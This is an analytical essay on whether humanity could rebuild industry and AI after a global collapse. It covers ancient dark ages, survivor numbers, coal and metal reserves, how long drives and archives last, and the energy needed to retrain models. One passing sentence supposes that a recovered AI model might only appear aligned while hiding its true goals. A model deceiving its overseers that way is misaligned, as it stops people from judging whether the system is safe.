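To outlast a collapse on Earth, a base on Mars would have to mine, refine and make chips for itself, which currently takes the combined industries of several countries. If it relied on imported chips, it would gradually lose them, just as a cut-off data centre on Earth would, and its inhabitants would also depend on machines for air and water. A settlement of robots and AI systems would be easier to maintain, because it would need power and spare parts but no air or food.

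Even explosive growth might not push industry off the planet right away. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If that doubled every year, after 13 years it would roughly equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would be a strong reason to build elsewhere in the solar system. Matching the Sun's entire output would take about 44 years. People might settle space earlier for safety, but only if they valued the protection enough to pay for it.

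Finnveden and colleagues think millions of years would be plenty of time to reach other solar systems. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could stay within a few neighbouring systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive. If many independent groups left in different directions, it might never be possible to coordinate them again, and no single collapse could reach them all.

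The main outside threat to a civilisation spread over many stars would be aliens. Finnveden and colleagues cite a model in which first contact is probably billions of years away. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he objects to talk of values lasting "forever". Either date would leave time for an enormous number of collapses and recoveries, so the difference hardly matters for repeated takeoffs.

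Settlements elsewhere in the solar system would escape a nuclear winter, an asteroid strike or a supervolcano on Earth, and probably a pandemic too if they stopped arrivals in time. They might not escape a war, because a power able to build settlements could also attack them. Hostile AI systems could reach a settlement by ship, and a malicious program could reach it by radio. If the settlement ran copies of the same AI as Earth, it would have the same hidden flaws. It could reduce these dangers by refusing all visitors and messages, but it might then miss calls for help from survivors on Earth.

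## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society

After a reset, another takeoff could happen only if the survivors or their descendants rebuilt an industrial society. Societies have often lost technology and later regained it, but none of those losses happened everywhere at once.

### Past dark ages

Around 1200 BC, fire and violence destroyed most of the palaces that governed Bronze Age Greece. Palace clerks had kept records of wool, grain and bronze in a script now called Linear B. Probably only a few dozen people at each palace could write it, and they seem to have used it for little except accounts. Once the palaces were gone, nobody needed the accounts, and the script died out. The Greeks also stopped building in stone on a large scale and abandoned many of their settlements. They had no writing for roughly 400 years, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading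 people from what is now Lebanon. Nobody could read Linear B again until 1952.

Losses after the fall of Rome varied by region, and Britain suffered some of the worst. Within a few decades of the end of Roman rule, around 410, people there had largely stopped using coins, throwing pots on a wheel and building in brick. The potter's wheel came back after two or three centuries, but brick-making took about eight. The population of the city of Rome fell from perhaps a million to tens of thousands. Western builders gave up large-scale concrete for more than a thousand years, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still there in Rome for them to see. Literacy survived, mainly in the Church, and so did a good part of Latin literature.

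A ruin shows that something can be built, but it doesn't supply the trained workers, taxes and customers that made it worth building. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes a speaker who says that aqueducts are "worthless without a society around them". Farming, herding and simple metalworking survived both collapses because any village could use them. Skills that depended on a large state or long-distance trade disappeared first.

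In both cases, other societies kept what the collapsed ones had lost. The Phoenicians went on writing, the eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted until 1453, and scholars in Baghdad translated Greek science into Arabic. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that every collapse in history has been local. A worldwide collapse would leave no other society to relearn from. A small case from the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, suggests how much that matters. The islanders lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, which cut them off from anyone who could have taught them again, and they went without for generations.

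Bostrom nevertheless finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but that makes rebuilding permanently impossible. He is judging from what he can imagine, since there are no worldwide cases to check against. Unlike the Torres Islanders, survivors of a modern collapse could learn from printed books when no living teacher remained.

Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at the University of Cambridge, disputes that past collapses were disasters for most people. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he argues that early states lived by extracting food and labour from their subjects, who often ate better and lived more freely once the state had gone. People in Europe grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, for example. The end of palaces and inscriptions in a dark age therefore shows that a state fell, but much less about how ordinary people lived. Kemp expects the next collapse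 to be worse, because most people can no longer feed themselves without industry and modern states have nuclear weapons. Even if everyone were healthier after a collapse, the loss of technology would still matter for a second takeoff.

### How many survivors it would take

Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* is the most detailed attempt to work out whether people would survive at all. She judges extinction within a generation to be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies but buildings and climate are unharmed, very unlikely if 90% die amid heavy damage and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving about 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

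These thresholds are low because a small group can restart a population. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. The world's roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases as a result, but the population still grew quickly.

Food is the more immediate difficulty. After a collapse, survivors could live at first on food left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez estimates that if billions of people were still alive, these supplies would run out within several months to a year, and she expects that people would fight over them. A much smaller population might live on them for a decade and learn to farm in that time. Many survivors would not need to learn, because between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

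Rodriguez's least encouraging evidence comes from explorers. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition were fit, trained and well supplied, but died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. She checked a best-selling survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved expeditions like this one. That is somewhat reassuring, but reading how to hunt a seal doesn't give someone the skill to catch one.

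Rodriguez also offers a calculation to show how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. She supposes that 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a disease that kept circulating, or a winter that outlasted everyone's stores, could kill many groups for the same reason. Having many groups would then offer much less protection. Rodriguez acknowledges this and describes her work as a first step. She reports spending only one to ten hours on each of several of its main questions.

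Survival is much easier than rebuilding. A group of 1,000 people might avoid extinction but could not staff a steelworks and the mines, farms and schools it depends on. If 8 million survivors increased by 1% a year, they would take about 400 years to reach 450 million, roughly the world's population in 1500. Small groups also tend to lose skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that most learners end up slightly worse than their teachers, and that a skill survives because a few learners surpass them. A small population has fewer of these exceptional learners, so a difficult craft can decay from one generation to the next.

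Despite these difficulties, MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if 99.9% of people died, leaving about 8 million. Bostrom puts the world's population 10,000 years ago, when farming was beginning, at about 5 million. Those people had no domesticated crops, metal tools or books, yet their descendants reached the industrial age. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, and "eventually" could mean a very long time.

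### How long rebuilding could take

The first transition from foraging to industry took about 5,000 years once it had started, according to the combined estimates for its three stages. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder has found that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from their earliest attempts at cultivation to established farming. In 2024 Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer used a large database of historical societies to compare the growth of states in 23 regions, and found that the development from a simple farming society to a complex pre-industrial one typically took about 2,500 years. The last stage is harder to date, but the share of workers in farming began to fall around 1500 in the countries that industrialised first, which suggests about 500 years.

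This total assumes a suitable climate and no long delays between stages, so it leaves out most of the time that people spent as foragers. But few catastrophes would send every survivor back to foraging. Seeds, livestock and farmers would probably survive in many places, which would remove the first 2,000 years from the total and perhaps much of the next 2,500.

Rodriguez tried to estimate the effect of such advantages in a separate draft, which she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020. She published it more than two years later, warning that it was incomplete, did not reflect changes in her views, and was probably substantially wrong in parts. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

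Her draft treats industrialisation as an event with a constant chance of happening each year. It takes the average wait to be 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farming and the Industrial Revolution, and divides this by a factor for survivors' advantages over early farmers. The factor ranges from about 3 to 90, which gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years. But people may have been lucky the first time. If they had only a 10% chance of industrialising as early as they did, the average wait would be about 90,000 years, and the same range of factors would give a recovery time of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

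The factor itself comes from multiplying several guesses together:

| What survivors would start with | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Ruins and machines, set against depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and simple medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
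| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the item Rodriguez calls very speculative. If those did not survive, the other four items would multiply the speed of recovery by about 0.5 to 9, and her estimate of 100 to 3,700 years would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her draft therefore supports a range from centuries to many millennia better than it supports any particular date.

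Recovery could also be much quicker than any historical average. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in roughly 50 years by using methods that other countries had already developed. Survivors of a collapse could learn some existing methods from old machines and books, and they would know from the start that electricity and antibiotics were worth pursuing. But China could buy equipment, hire foreign engineers and sell to foreign customers. Without any of these, 50 years looks very optimistic for a society starting from farming villages.

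Industrialisation, the last step, is the most likely to cause a long delay, because the Industrial Revolution started only once, in Britain. As with other single origins, this could mean that it was improbable or that the first success prevented a second. By the eighteenth century, ships carried goods and ideas around the world, so other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialise independently. China under the Song dynasty may have come close in the eleventh century, when it had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, but growth stalled. Historians disagree about whether Song China lacked something essential or was unlucky.

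A long delay before industrialising again would probably add little risk of natural extinction. Our genus has lasted so long that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. On that basis, Rodriguez gives survivors at least a 97% chance of lasting until they industrialise, even if that takes tens of thousands of years. However, this estimate counts only natural extinction as failure, and a society that survived without ever industrialising would not have a second takeoff either.

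### The argument that industry gets only one chance

The best-known reason for expecting that survivors could never rebuild is that industrial society has already used up the easily extracted coal and ore it needed to get started. The chemist Harrison Brown made this argument in *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954). The first industrial societies had coal near the surface and ores rich enough to work with simple tools. Their successors have to dig deeper and process far poorer ores, which requires powerful machines. If those machines stopped, Brown reasoned, people might not be able to get the materials to build new ones.

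The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that once coal, oil and high-grade ores were gone, no species, however able, could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. A planet would therefore have "one chance, and one chance only". If Hoyle was right, a dark age after superintelligence would be permanent, and no further takeoff would follow.

Metals are the weakest part of the case, because using a metal does not destroy it. People have moved large amounts from the ground into cities, often in a purer form than any ore. Rich countries have around ten tonnes of iron and steel per person in buildings, vehicles and machines. Britain in 1800 made about 20 kilograms of iron per person a year, so ten tonnes per person equals 500 years of production at that rate. If 99.9% of people died, each survivor would have a thousand times as much. The world also has roughly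 400 million tonnes of copper in use, whereas in 1800 it probably mined less than 20,000 tonnes a year. Survivors would also inherit aluminium, which melts in a charcoal fire but which the first industrial societies could not extract from ore.

Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation, collected many examples of what people can make from scrap. In the 1980s one machinist built a whole metalworking shop out of clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Civilians in the Bosnian War made floating generators from car alternators. Inventors took two or three centuries to perfect the long, accurate screw needed to make precise machines, but a survivor could take one from an abandoned lathe.

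Salvage has a time limit, though. Thin steel rusts away within decades, and after several centuries much of the iron in a ruined city would be rust. Remelting also loses metal. If each melting lost 5%, half would be gone after about 13 rounds. These losses would be serious for a society that took a thousand years to rebuild its furnaces, but they would not stop it from making iron. Rust is iron oxide, as is most iron ore, and the Earth still has plenty of ordinary iron ore. Copper would be harder to replace, since most of the ore now mined contains less than 1% copper, but it also corrodes much more slowly.

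Energy is a more serious problem, because burning coal or oil uses it up. But there is still plenty of coal, unlike in the world Hoyle imagined. Proven reserves are about a trillion tonnes, and the world burns roughly nine billion tonnes a year. Britain mined about 1.3 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1830, the period in which it industrialised. A second Industrial Revolution on that scale would need about 0.1% of those reserves.

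The difficulty for survivors would be reaching the coal. Many of Britain's shallow seams have been mined out, and its remaining coal lies deep underground in mines that would flood without pumps. But mines in Wyoming and Australia's Latrobe Valley work seams tens of metres thick close to the surface. People with hand tools could probably dig some coal at places like these, though far more slowly than today's machines. Australia is also one of the countries where the most people might survive a nuclear winter, and it has some of the world's largest iron ore deposits.

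Dartnell examined the harder case, a world with no usable fossil fuels, in a 2015 essay for *Aeon*. In a passage reprinted in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he asks whether anyone without easily mined coal would have had the chance to test wasteful early steam engines. The first successful ones turned less than 1% of the energy in their coal into useful work, but they were worth running because they pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Without those mines, inventors might have given up before they arrived at a good engine. Survivors with a textbook or a rusted turbine could skip that stage, but they would still need the skill to make parts that fit.

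Survivors would also need intense heat to make steel, glass, brick and cement. According to a passage quoted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, mirrors can concentrate sunlight enough to raise steam, but it is difficult to reach the temperature of a blast furnace with them. Industry therefore has to burn something, and the obvious alternative to fossil fuels is charcoal, which people make by heating wood with little air. Brazil still produces several million tonnes of iron a year with charcoal.

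By rough estimates, charcoal could start an industrial society but not support one as large as ours. A hectare of temperate woodland can supply about four tonnes of dry wood a year without shrinking, enough to make about one tonne of charcoal. A modern charcoal furnace needs about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal to make a tonne of iron. To match Britain's iron output in 1800, about 200,000 tonnes a year, survivors would need around 1,400 square kilometres of woodland, slightly less than the area of Greater London. Older furnaces used several times as much charcoal, but the land would still be easy to find in a nearly empty world. Matching today's world iron output would take about a billion hectares of woodland, a quarter of all the forest on Earth.

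Running water could supply much of the other energy survivors would need. It drove many of Britain's first cotton mills, and dams now generate about as much electricity each year as the world produced from all sources in the late 1960s. Some of the dams' turbines would keep working for decades after a collapse, and the rivers could still provide power after those turbines failed. Electricity can melt scrap steel, drive machines and make aluminium. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That is enough energy to melt about a hundred tonnes of scrap steel, though a furnace would need the power in much larger bursts.

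Oil would be the hardest fuel to recover, since the easy wells ran dry long ago. But Britain industrialised without it, and during the Second World War people in Europe ran hundreds of thousands of vehicles on gas made from wood. Survivors could also work around smaller shortages. Miners have taken most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, for instance, but chemists can get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral.

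So Brown and Hoyle were probably wrong that a second industrial society is impossible, but right that it would be harder to build. The average American uses energy at the rate of about 14 horses working day and night. Wood and rivers could not provide that much for billions of people. Expensive energy might stall recovery altogether. If output grew more slowly than the population, each generation would be as poor as the last and would have little to spare for schools or experiments, much like the poverty trap in Roodman's model. The first places to industrialise would probably be ones with large rivers, fast-growing forests or shallow coal.

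Experts still differ about how much this matters. MacAskill (2022) was optimistic about recovery unless the world had used up all its fossil fuels, and noted that Dartnell thought reindustrialising without them would be difficult. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, he put the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources and below 90% if the easily accessible fossil fuels were gone. On those figures, losing the fuels at least doubles the chance of failure but still leaves recovery likely.

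### What a second and a third collapse would leave

If civilisation recovered once, that would not show it could recover ten times. Rodriguez wrote in her draft that there might be enough natural resources for one recovery or even a few, but that it was much less obvious there would be enough for many.

How quickly successive civilisations used up the planet's resources would depend on how long each lasted at its peak. Industrial society has so far burned very roughly 400 billion tonnes of coal. If each successor burned the same amount before it fell, today's proven reserves would supply two and a half of them, and each would face deeper and poorer seams than the one before. A civilisation that collapsed soon after industrialising would use hardly any coal, but one that burned it at today's rate for another century would use about 90% of the reserves.

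A takeoff could speed this up. If an AI-run economy were powered by coal and doubled its coal use every year from today's level, it would exhaust the proven reserves in about seven years. But solar or nuclear power would probably be a better choice, and the economy might leave behind far more refined metal than exists now. A reset late in a takeoff could therefore leave survivors with either far fewer resources or far more.

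Some resources renew themselves between collapses. Forests grow back within a century or two if the climate allows, and rain keeps filling the rivers. A society that industrialised on wood and water would leave the next one in much the same position, whereas one that relied on shallow coal and scrap would leave it with less to use. The number of possible recoveries therefore depends mainly on whether renewable energy alone is enough to restart industry. Nobody has tried to industrialise this way, since even countries that relied largely on hydropower, such as Norway, could import machines from places that had coal.

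Climate may limit recovery more than fuel does. Part of the carbon dioxide from each industrial age would stay in the air for many thousands of years, so a third or fourth society might face warming from all the earlier ones. Farming may have depended on the warm, stable climate that followed the last ice age. If repeated industrial ages ended that stability, survivors might struggle even to farm, which looks like the easiest step in the historical record.

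One study suggests that repeated setbacks can help populations recover. In 2024, Philip Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to track the rise and fall of human populations in many regions over the last 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, though the longest lasted about 2,000, and populations that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster. But these were foragers and early farmers, who did not depend on coal or copper ore that could run out, and their neighbours had usually not collapsed at the same time.

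Bostrom gives a further reason to doubt that the cycle could go on forever. Whatever caused the collapses would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that understood the danger and tried to prevent it, without ever killing everyone. He thinks even a cycle lasting many millennia would eventually end, either in extinction or in a civilisation that no longer collapsed. Resource depletion adds a third possible ending, in which people survive indefinitely but industry has become too difficult to restart.

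## What knowledge, chips and models would survive

A society that had rebuilt its industry after a reset could still be far from advanced AI, and how far would depend partly on what it inherited. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that developers produce through training. Running it also takes software, chips and people who know how to use them together. Once the power failed, these would disappear at very different speeds. Some drives could lose data within months, while research papers in a dry library could last for centuries.

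### Drives, chips and software without power

Data centres keep much of their data on solid-state drives, which record bits as electric charge that slowly leaks away. A running drive makes up for this by moving and rewriting its data, but a drive without power can't. Intel (2012) explains that the industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its rated life to hold data for one year at 30 °C, and a data-centre drive for only three months at 40 °C. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* therefore advises customers to switch their systems back on after two months and leave them running for at least two weeks.

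These are minimums for heavily used drives. Every rewrite damages the cells, so a lightly used drive keeps its data much longer. Intel estimated that its largest consumer model of the time would hold data for more than 25 years after one year of ordinary use. That model stored two bits in each cell, whereas many newer drives store three or four, which leaves less margin for lost charge. Cool storage also helps. *How safe is your SSD-stored data?* (Bushell-Embling, 2015) reports that every extra 5 °C halves the time that some drives keep their data. But Intel also describes a second kind of leakage that temperature hardly affects, so cold storage wouldn't preserve the data on a badly worn drive for long.

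Hard drives store bits magnetically and last longer on a shelf. Mix's *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024) reports that about a fifth of the 1990s hard drives that clients ask the archiving company Iron Mountain to work on are unreadable. If drives kept failing at that rate, nearly half would still work after a century. The true share would probably be much lower, because motors and lubricants deteriorate and few drives would spend the century in a professional vault.

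Archives usually store data on magnetic tape. In Microsoft's *Sealed in glass*, the engineer Ant Rowstron says a hard drive might last five years and a tape perhaps ten before somebody has to copy the data. He was working on a rival medium, and his figures seem to describe when a careful operator should copy the data, not when it becomes unreadable. Tape manufacturers usually claim that tapes last up to 30 years in a cool, dry store.

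These limits matter little while people keep making copies. One reader of MacAskill's draft pointed out that a few gigabytes of research papers cost almost nothing to copy, so the information could outlive any single device. Survivors with a small hydroelectric plant and a stock of spare drives could keep copying for decades, but to continue for centuries they would have to make new drives.

Most AI chips in constant use would fail within a few decades. Stored chips would avoid that wear, but the boards around them would still age. Many power supplies contain electrolytic capacitors, which hold a liquid that gradually dries out. Manufacturers generally treat about 15 years as the practical limit for these capacitors, because their rubber seals age even in gentle conditions.

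Hobbyists keep computers from the 1970s running by replacing capacitors by hand. An AI server would be much harder to repair because it has thousands of tiny solder joints and memory bonded closely to its processors. Its startup code is also stored in flash memory, which manufacturers usually rate for about 20 years. A century-old AI server would therefore probably not start, even if its processors still worked.

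MacAskill adds that an old model needs compatible drivers, operating systems and libraries, and that some systems work only after contacting a licence server, which would no longer exist. Losing this software seems a smaller obstacle than losing the weights. A language model's calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, and programmers have run small models with under a thousand lines of code. Engineers with intact weights and a good description of the model could write new software for whatever computers they had. Without the weights, they would have to train a model again. Leading companies keep their best weights secret, so few copies exist outside their own data centres.

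### Long-lived archives

The best-known attempt to preserve software through a catastrophe is the Arctic Code Vault of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub (2020) announced that its partners had deposited 186 reels of film in Svalbard, about 1,000 kilometres north of mainland Norway, on 8 July 2020. The film holds a snapshot of every active public project on the site as of 2 February that year, with 21 terabytes of code stored as tiny QR codes. New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive* says the film is polyester coated with silver compounds and could last up to 1,000 years, based on simulated ageing tests by its maker, Piql. ScienceAlert gives the design life as 500 years.

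People would need a light source, a camera and a computer to read the film, according to Freethink's *Inside the arctic vault protecting human culture from an apocalypse*. Each reel begins with instructions in five languages. People could in theory read the film without a computer, but this would be "very tedious and difficult", according to the guide quoted in PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database*. A frame has about 8.8 million pixels, so someone who wrote down one pixel a second, day and night, would need more than three months to copy a single frame.

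GitHub later added a Tech Tree, a collection of works on computers, software and the technologies they depend on, which people can read without decoding anything. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* reports that the vault also contains full copies of Wikipedia and of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The vault's snapshot predates most research on aligning large language models and all of today's leading models. But the main machine-learning toolkits were already on GitHub by then, so a later society could learn more from the vault about training neural networks than about controlling them.

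Glass may last far longer than film. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes a laser that writes hundreds of layers of marks inside a two-millimetre-thick plate of the glass used in kitchen cookware. Accelerated ageing tests suggest that the data would last at least 10,000 years. Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, gives a capacity of two terabytes per piece, compared with 4.8 terabytes in the purer glass used earlier. Reading a piece takes a microscope, a camera and machine-learning software to interpret the marks, so survivors might need some machine learning before they could read an archive that explains it. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black says that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

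A simpler method stores much less data. In *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) etched QR codes into the surface of glass, where they can be seen with an ordinary optical microscope. A computer still has to clean up the images and decode them. The researchers estimate that a disc could hold 2.85 gigabytes, enough for roughly a thousand research papers.

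Li and colleagues also note that DNA could in theory preserve data for thousands of years. Scientists have sequenced DNA about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland, though it survived only in fragments. Reading a DNA archive would require a sequencing machine, specialised chemicals and a computer, and a recovering society would probably have computers long before it had sequencing machines.

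Paper and microfilm are much easier to read, and MacAskill notes that both can last for centuries in decent conditions. But they hold little data. The table shows this for a model with a trillion one-byte weights, or one terabyte. The figures for paper and microfilm assume two printed characters per byte, 3,000 characters per page, 300 pages per book and 2,500 pages per roll.

| Medium | Rough life without power | What a reader needs | Amount needed for the model |
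|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Three months to more than 25 years | A compatible computer | One drive |
| Hard drive | About four-fifths readable after 30 years | A compatible computer | One drive |
| Tape | 10 to 30 years | A matching tape drive and a computer | One cartridge |
| Archival film with QR codes | 500 to 1,000 years | A light, a camera and a computer | About 9 reels |
| Glass with internal layers | At least 10,000 years | A microscope, a camera and machine-learning software | One piece |
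| DNA | Thousands of years in theory | A sequencing machine, chemicals and a computer | A speck |
| Microfilm | About 500 years | A lens and a light | About 270,000 rolls |
| Acid-free paper | Several centuries | Knowledge of the language | About 2.2 million books |

Nobody is likely to print a model's weights, but the ideas behind the model take up far less space. Another reader of MacAskill's draft thought the most important algorithmic insights would fit into a small book, if later engineers were willing to put a lot of hard work into applying them. A thousand alignment papers of 30 pages each would fill about 100 volumes. MacAskill recommends storing key alignment research on paper, microfilm or etched metal in several places, which would cost very little compared with training a model. Unless somebody also preserves weights on film or glass, a later society is much more likely to inherit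 books about AI than a model it could run.

### Know-how and its recovery

Books and papers leave out much of what practitioners know. MacAskill gives examples from alignment research, such as which training tricks work in practice, how to interpret a model's puzzling behaviour, and what researchers tried without success. Very few people have this knowledge. If there were 2,000 alignment specialists and a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity at random, about 20 of them would survive, compared with at least 10 million subsistence farmers. Those 20 would be scattered around the world and busy finding food, and unless they trained successors, their unwritten knowledge would be lost within a lifetime.

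For these reasons, MacAskill expects a later society to have lost nearly all alignment knowledge unless people had deliberately preserved it. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, is more hopeful, though he says he has no strong view overall. He expects a later society to invest heavily in studying its predecessor, partly because historians would be fascinated and partly because it would be very profitable. Many of today's richest people did well by anticipating which technologies would matter. A society with access to old records could learn which ones had mattered before, and scientists could learn which fields were worth entering. Putz thinks this effort might overcome serious difficulties, including old hard drives that were hard to decipher, especially once the society was close to building advanced AI itself.

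There is some historical support for this. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from scrolls too fragile to unroll. A society on the verge of advanced AI would have similar tools just when it most needed old alignment research.

But the ink was still there in the scrolls. Once a flash cell has lost its charge, there may be nothing left to recover, however much money people spend. Most drives would still be readable in the first few years, when survivors had more urgent things to do, but unreadable by the time there were wealthy historians to study them. Putz's argument is therefore convincing for paper, film and glass, but much less so for weights and laboratory notes that exist only on drives. It is also stronger for a setback of 30 years than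 for one of 500, because after 30 years people who had worked on AI would still be alive to help.

Putz also argues that a later society would probably know very early on that its predecessor had built something like AGI, even if it recovered no technical details. Old newspapers would be enough to show this. He expects this knowledge to change how the society governed the technology. Developers and governments would be dealing with something that had happened before, possibly with a record of how it went wrong, whereas people today still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible.

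A later society might also rediscover alignment methods that it couldn't recover. A reader of MacAskill's draft observed that some of today's alignment methods, including reinforcement learning, are closely related to the methods that make AI capable. Developers who worked out how to build advanced AI would then probably also work out how to align it. This is reassuring only if such methods are good enough to align superintelligence. If the first civilisation had needed a subtler technique that didn't make AI more capable, its successors could easily build superintelligence without finding it.

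### Training a new model or restarting an old one

Without usable weights, a later society would have to train its own model, and the electricity this takes depends heavily on its chips and algorithms. Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size that outside researchers have estimated for Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, uses 40% of that capacity in practice and draws 700 watts. The speed and power are close to those of Nvidia's H100 chip, and Meta reported using about 40% of its H100s' capacity when it trained Llama 3. The run then takes

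5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

This is about 40,000 chip-years, so 100,000 chips would finish in just under five months. At 700 watts each, they would use about 240 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Suppose the rebuilt society's chips do 1,000 times less work per unit of electricity, which would make them roughly as efficient as the graphics chips of the mid-2000s. The same run would then take about 240 terawatt-hours. That is about half of what the world's data centres used in 2025 (between 450 and 500 terawatt-hours), and roughly what the whole United States generated in a year in the early 1940s. Spreading the run over ten years would cut this to 24 terawatt-hours a year, but the society would need about four million 700-watt chips running the whole time.

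The real energy use would probably be higher. The 700-watt figure covers only the chip, and the rest of the server and its cooling can roughly double it. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. No run of this size is known to have produced superintelligence, so a second takeoff might need a much larger run.

If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they have been doing, a little over six years of progress would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 1,000, enough to offset the poorer chips. If the first civilisation had made that much further progress before it fell, and a later society recovered the methods, the training run would again take 240 gigawatt-hours, which the Hoover Dam generates in about a month. If the later society instead had algorithms six years behind today's, the run would take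 about 240,000 terawatt-hours, roughly eight times the electricity the world now generates in a year.

A good book on algorithms could therefore help as much as a thousandfold improvement in chips. In practice the gain might be smaller, because some methods help only in very large models or depend on features of modern chips. A later society would also need data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or roughly 60 terabytes of text, taken largely from an internet that would no longer exist. That is nearly three times as much data as GitHub stored in Svalbard.

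Restarting an old model takes far less computing. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 400-token answer. A 700-watt chip 1,000 times slower than an H100 would take a little over half an hour and use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, provided it had enough memory for the weights. If the model reasoned at length and produced 100 times as many tokens, the answer would take a little over two days and about 40 kilowatt-hours. A superintelligence might be larger, but a small power station could still power it.

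A society with primitive chips and an intact set of weights might be able to run an old superintelligence decades before it could train a new one, in which case the setback would not have been a full reset.

### Safer AI or earlier AI

Recovered knowledge could make a rerun safer, but could also make it happen sooner. If a later society's chips doubled in efficiency every two years, a thousandfold improvement would take about 20 years. Recovering algorithms that were 1,000 times more efficient would therefore make the same training run affordable about 20 years earlier. Putz suggests that investors who knew how profitable AI had been might also fund deep learning much sooner than investors did the first time. He thinks the resulting growth could help by giving people more to share and less reason to fight, but he also worries that AI progress is already frighteningly fast and could be even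 faster the second time.

The balance between alignment knowledge and the knowledge needed to build AI may therefore matter more than the total. One of MacAskill's readers suggested comparing how much of each a society would lose. On this view, a society that kept its training methods but lost its alignment research would be worse off than one that lost both. That outcome is plausible if what survives is left to chance, since there are far more books and programs about machine learning than about alignment.

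The same reader then wondered whether keeping the training methods might help. If chips were the main constraint, developers who already had good algorithms could build moderately capable models for alignment research while chips were still scarce. They would also be less likely to suddenly discover a much better algorithm when chips were plentiful and capabilities could jump. But a society with better algorithms would need less hardware to build something dangerous, so more groups could attempt it.

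Archivists would find it hard to preserve alignment research without also preserving research that makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training, began largely as work on alignment but also helped to turn language models into commercial products. The alignment papers would also be useless without any explanation of how models work. Archivists could still favour evaluations, accounts of failures and methods for detecting deception, and leave out the details that make training cheaper.

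Preserving a whole model would be riskier. MacAskill suggests that keeping copies of aligned systems might be worthwhile, although he expects this to be technically difficult. An aligned superintelligence could teach survivors what no book had recorded, including how to align its successors. But people who found a model centuries later might have a copy of the system that caused the collapse, and they would have trouble telling whether it was aligned or only appeared to be, especially if they had lost the tests its developers used.

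## Whether a rebuilt society would develop AI again

A society could recover steel, electricity and railways and still never build advanced AI. Britain was an industrial country for more than a century before it had an electronic computer. A rebuilt society might stay at that level much longer, either because nobody took the next steps or because people refused to.

### Reasons to expect AI to return

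The most general reason to expect AI to return is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. If a society neglects one route to a capability, Bostrom expects that it will find another, or that general progress will make the neglected route take very little effort.

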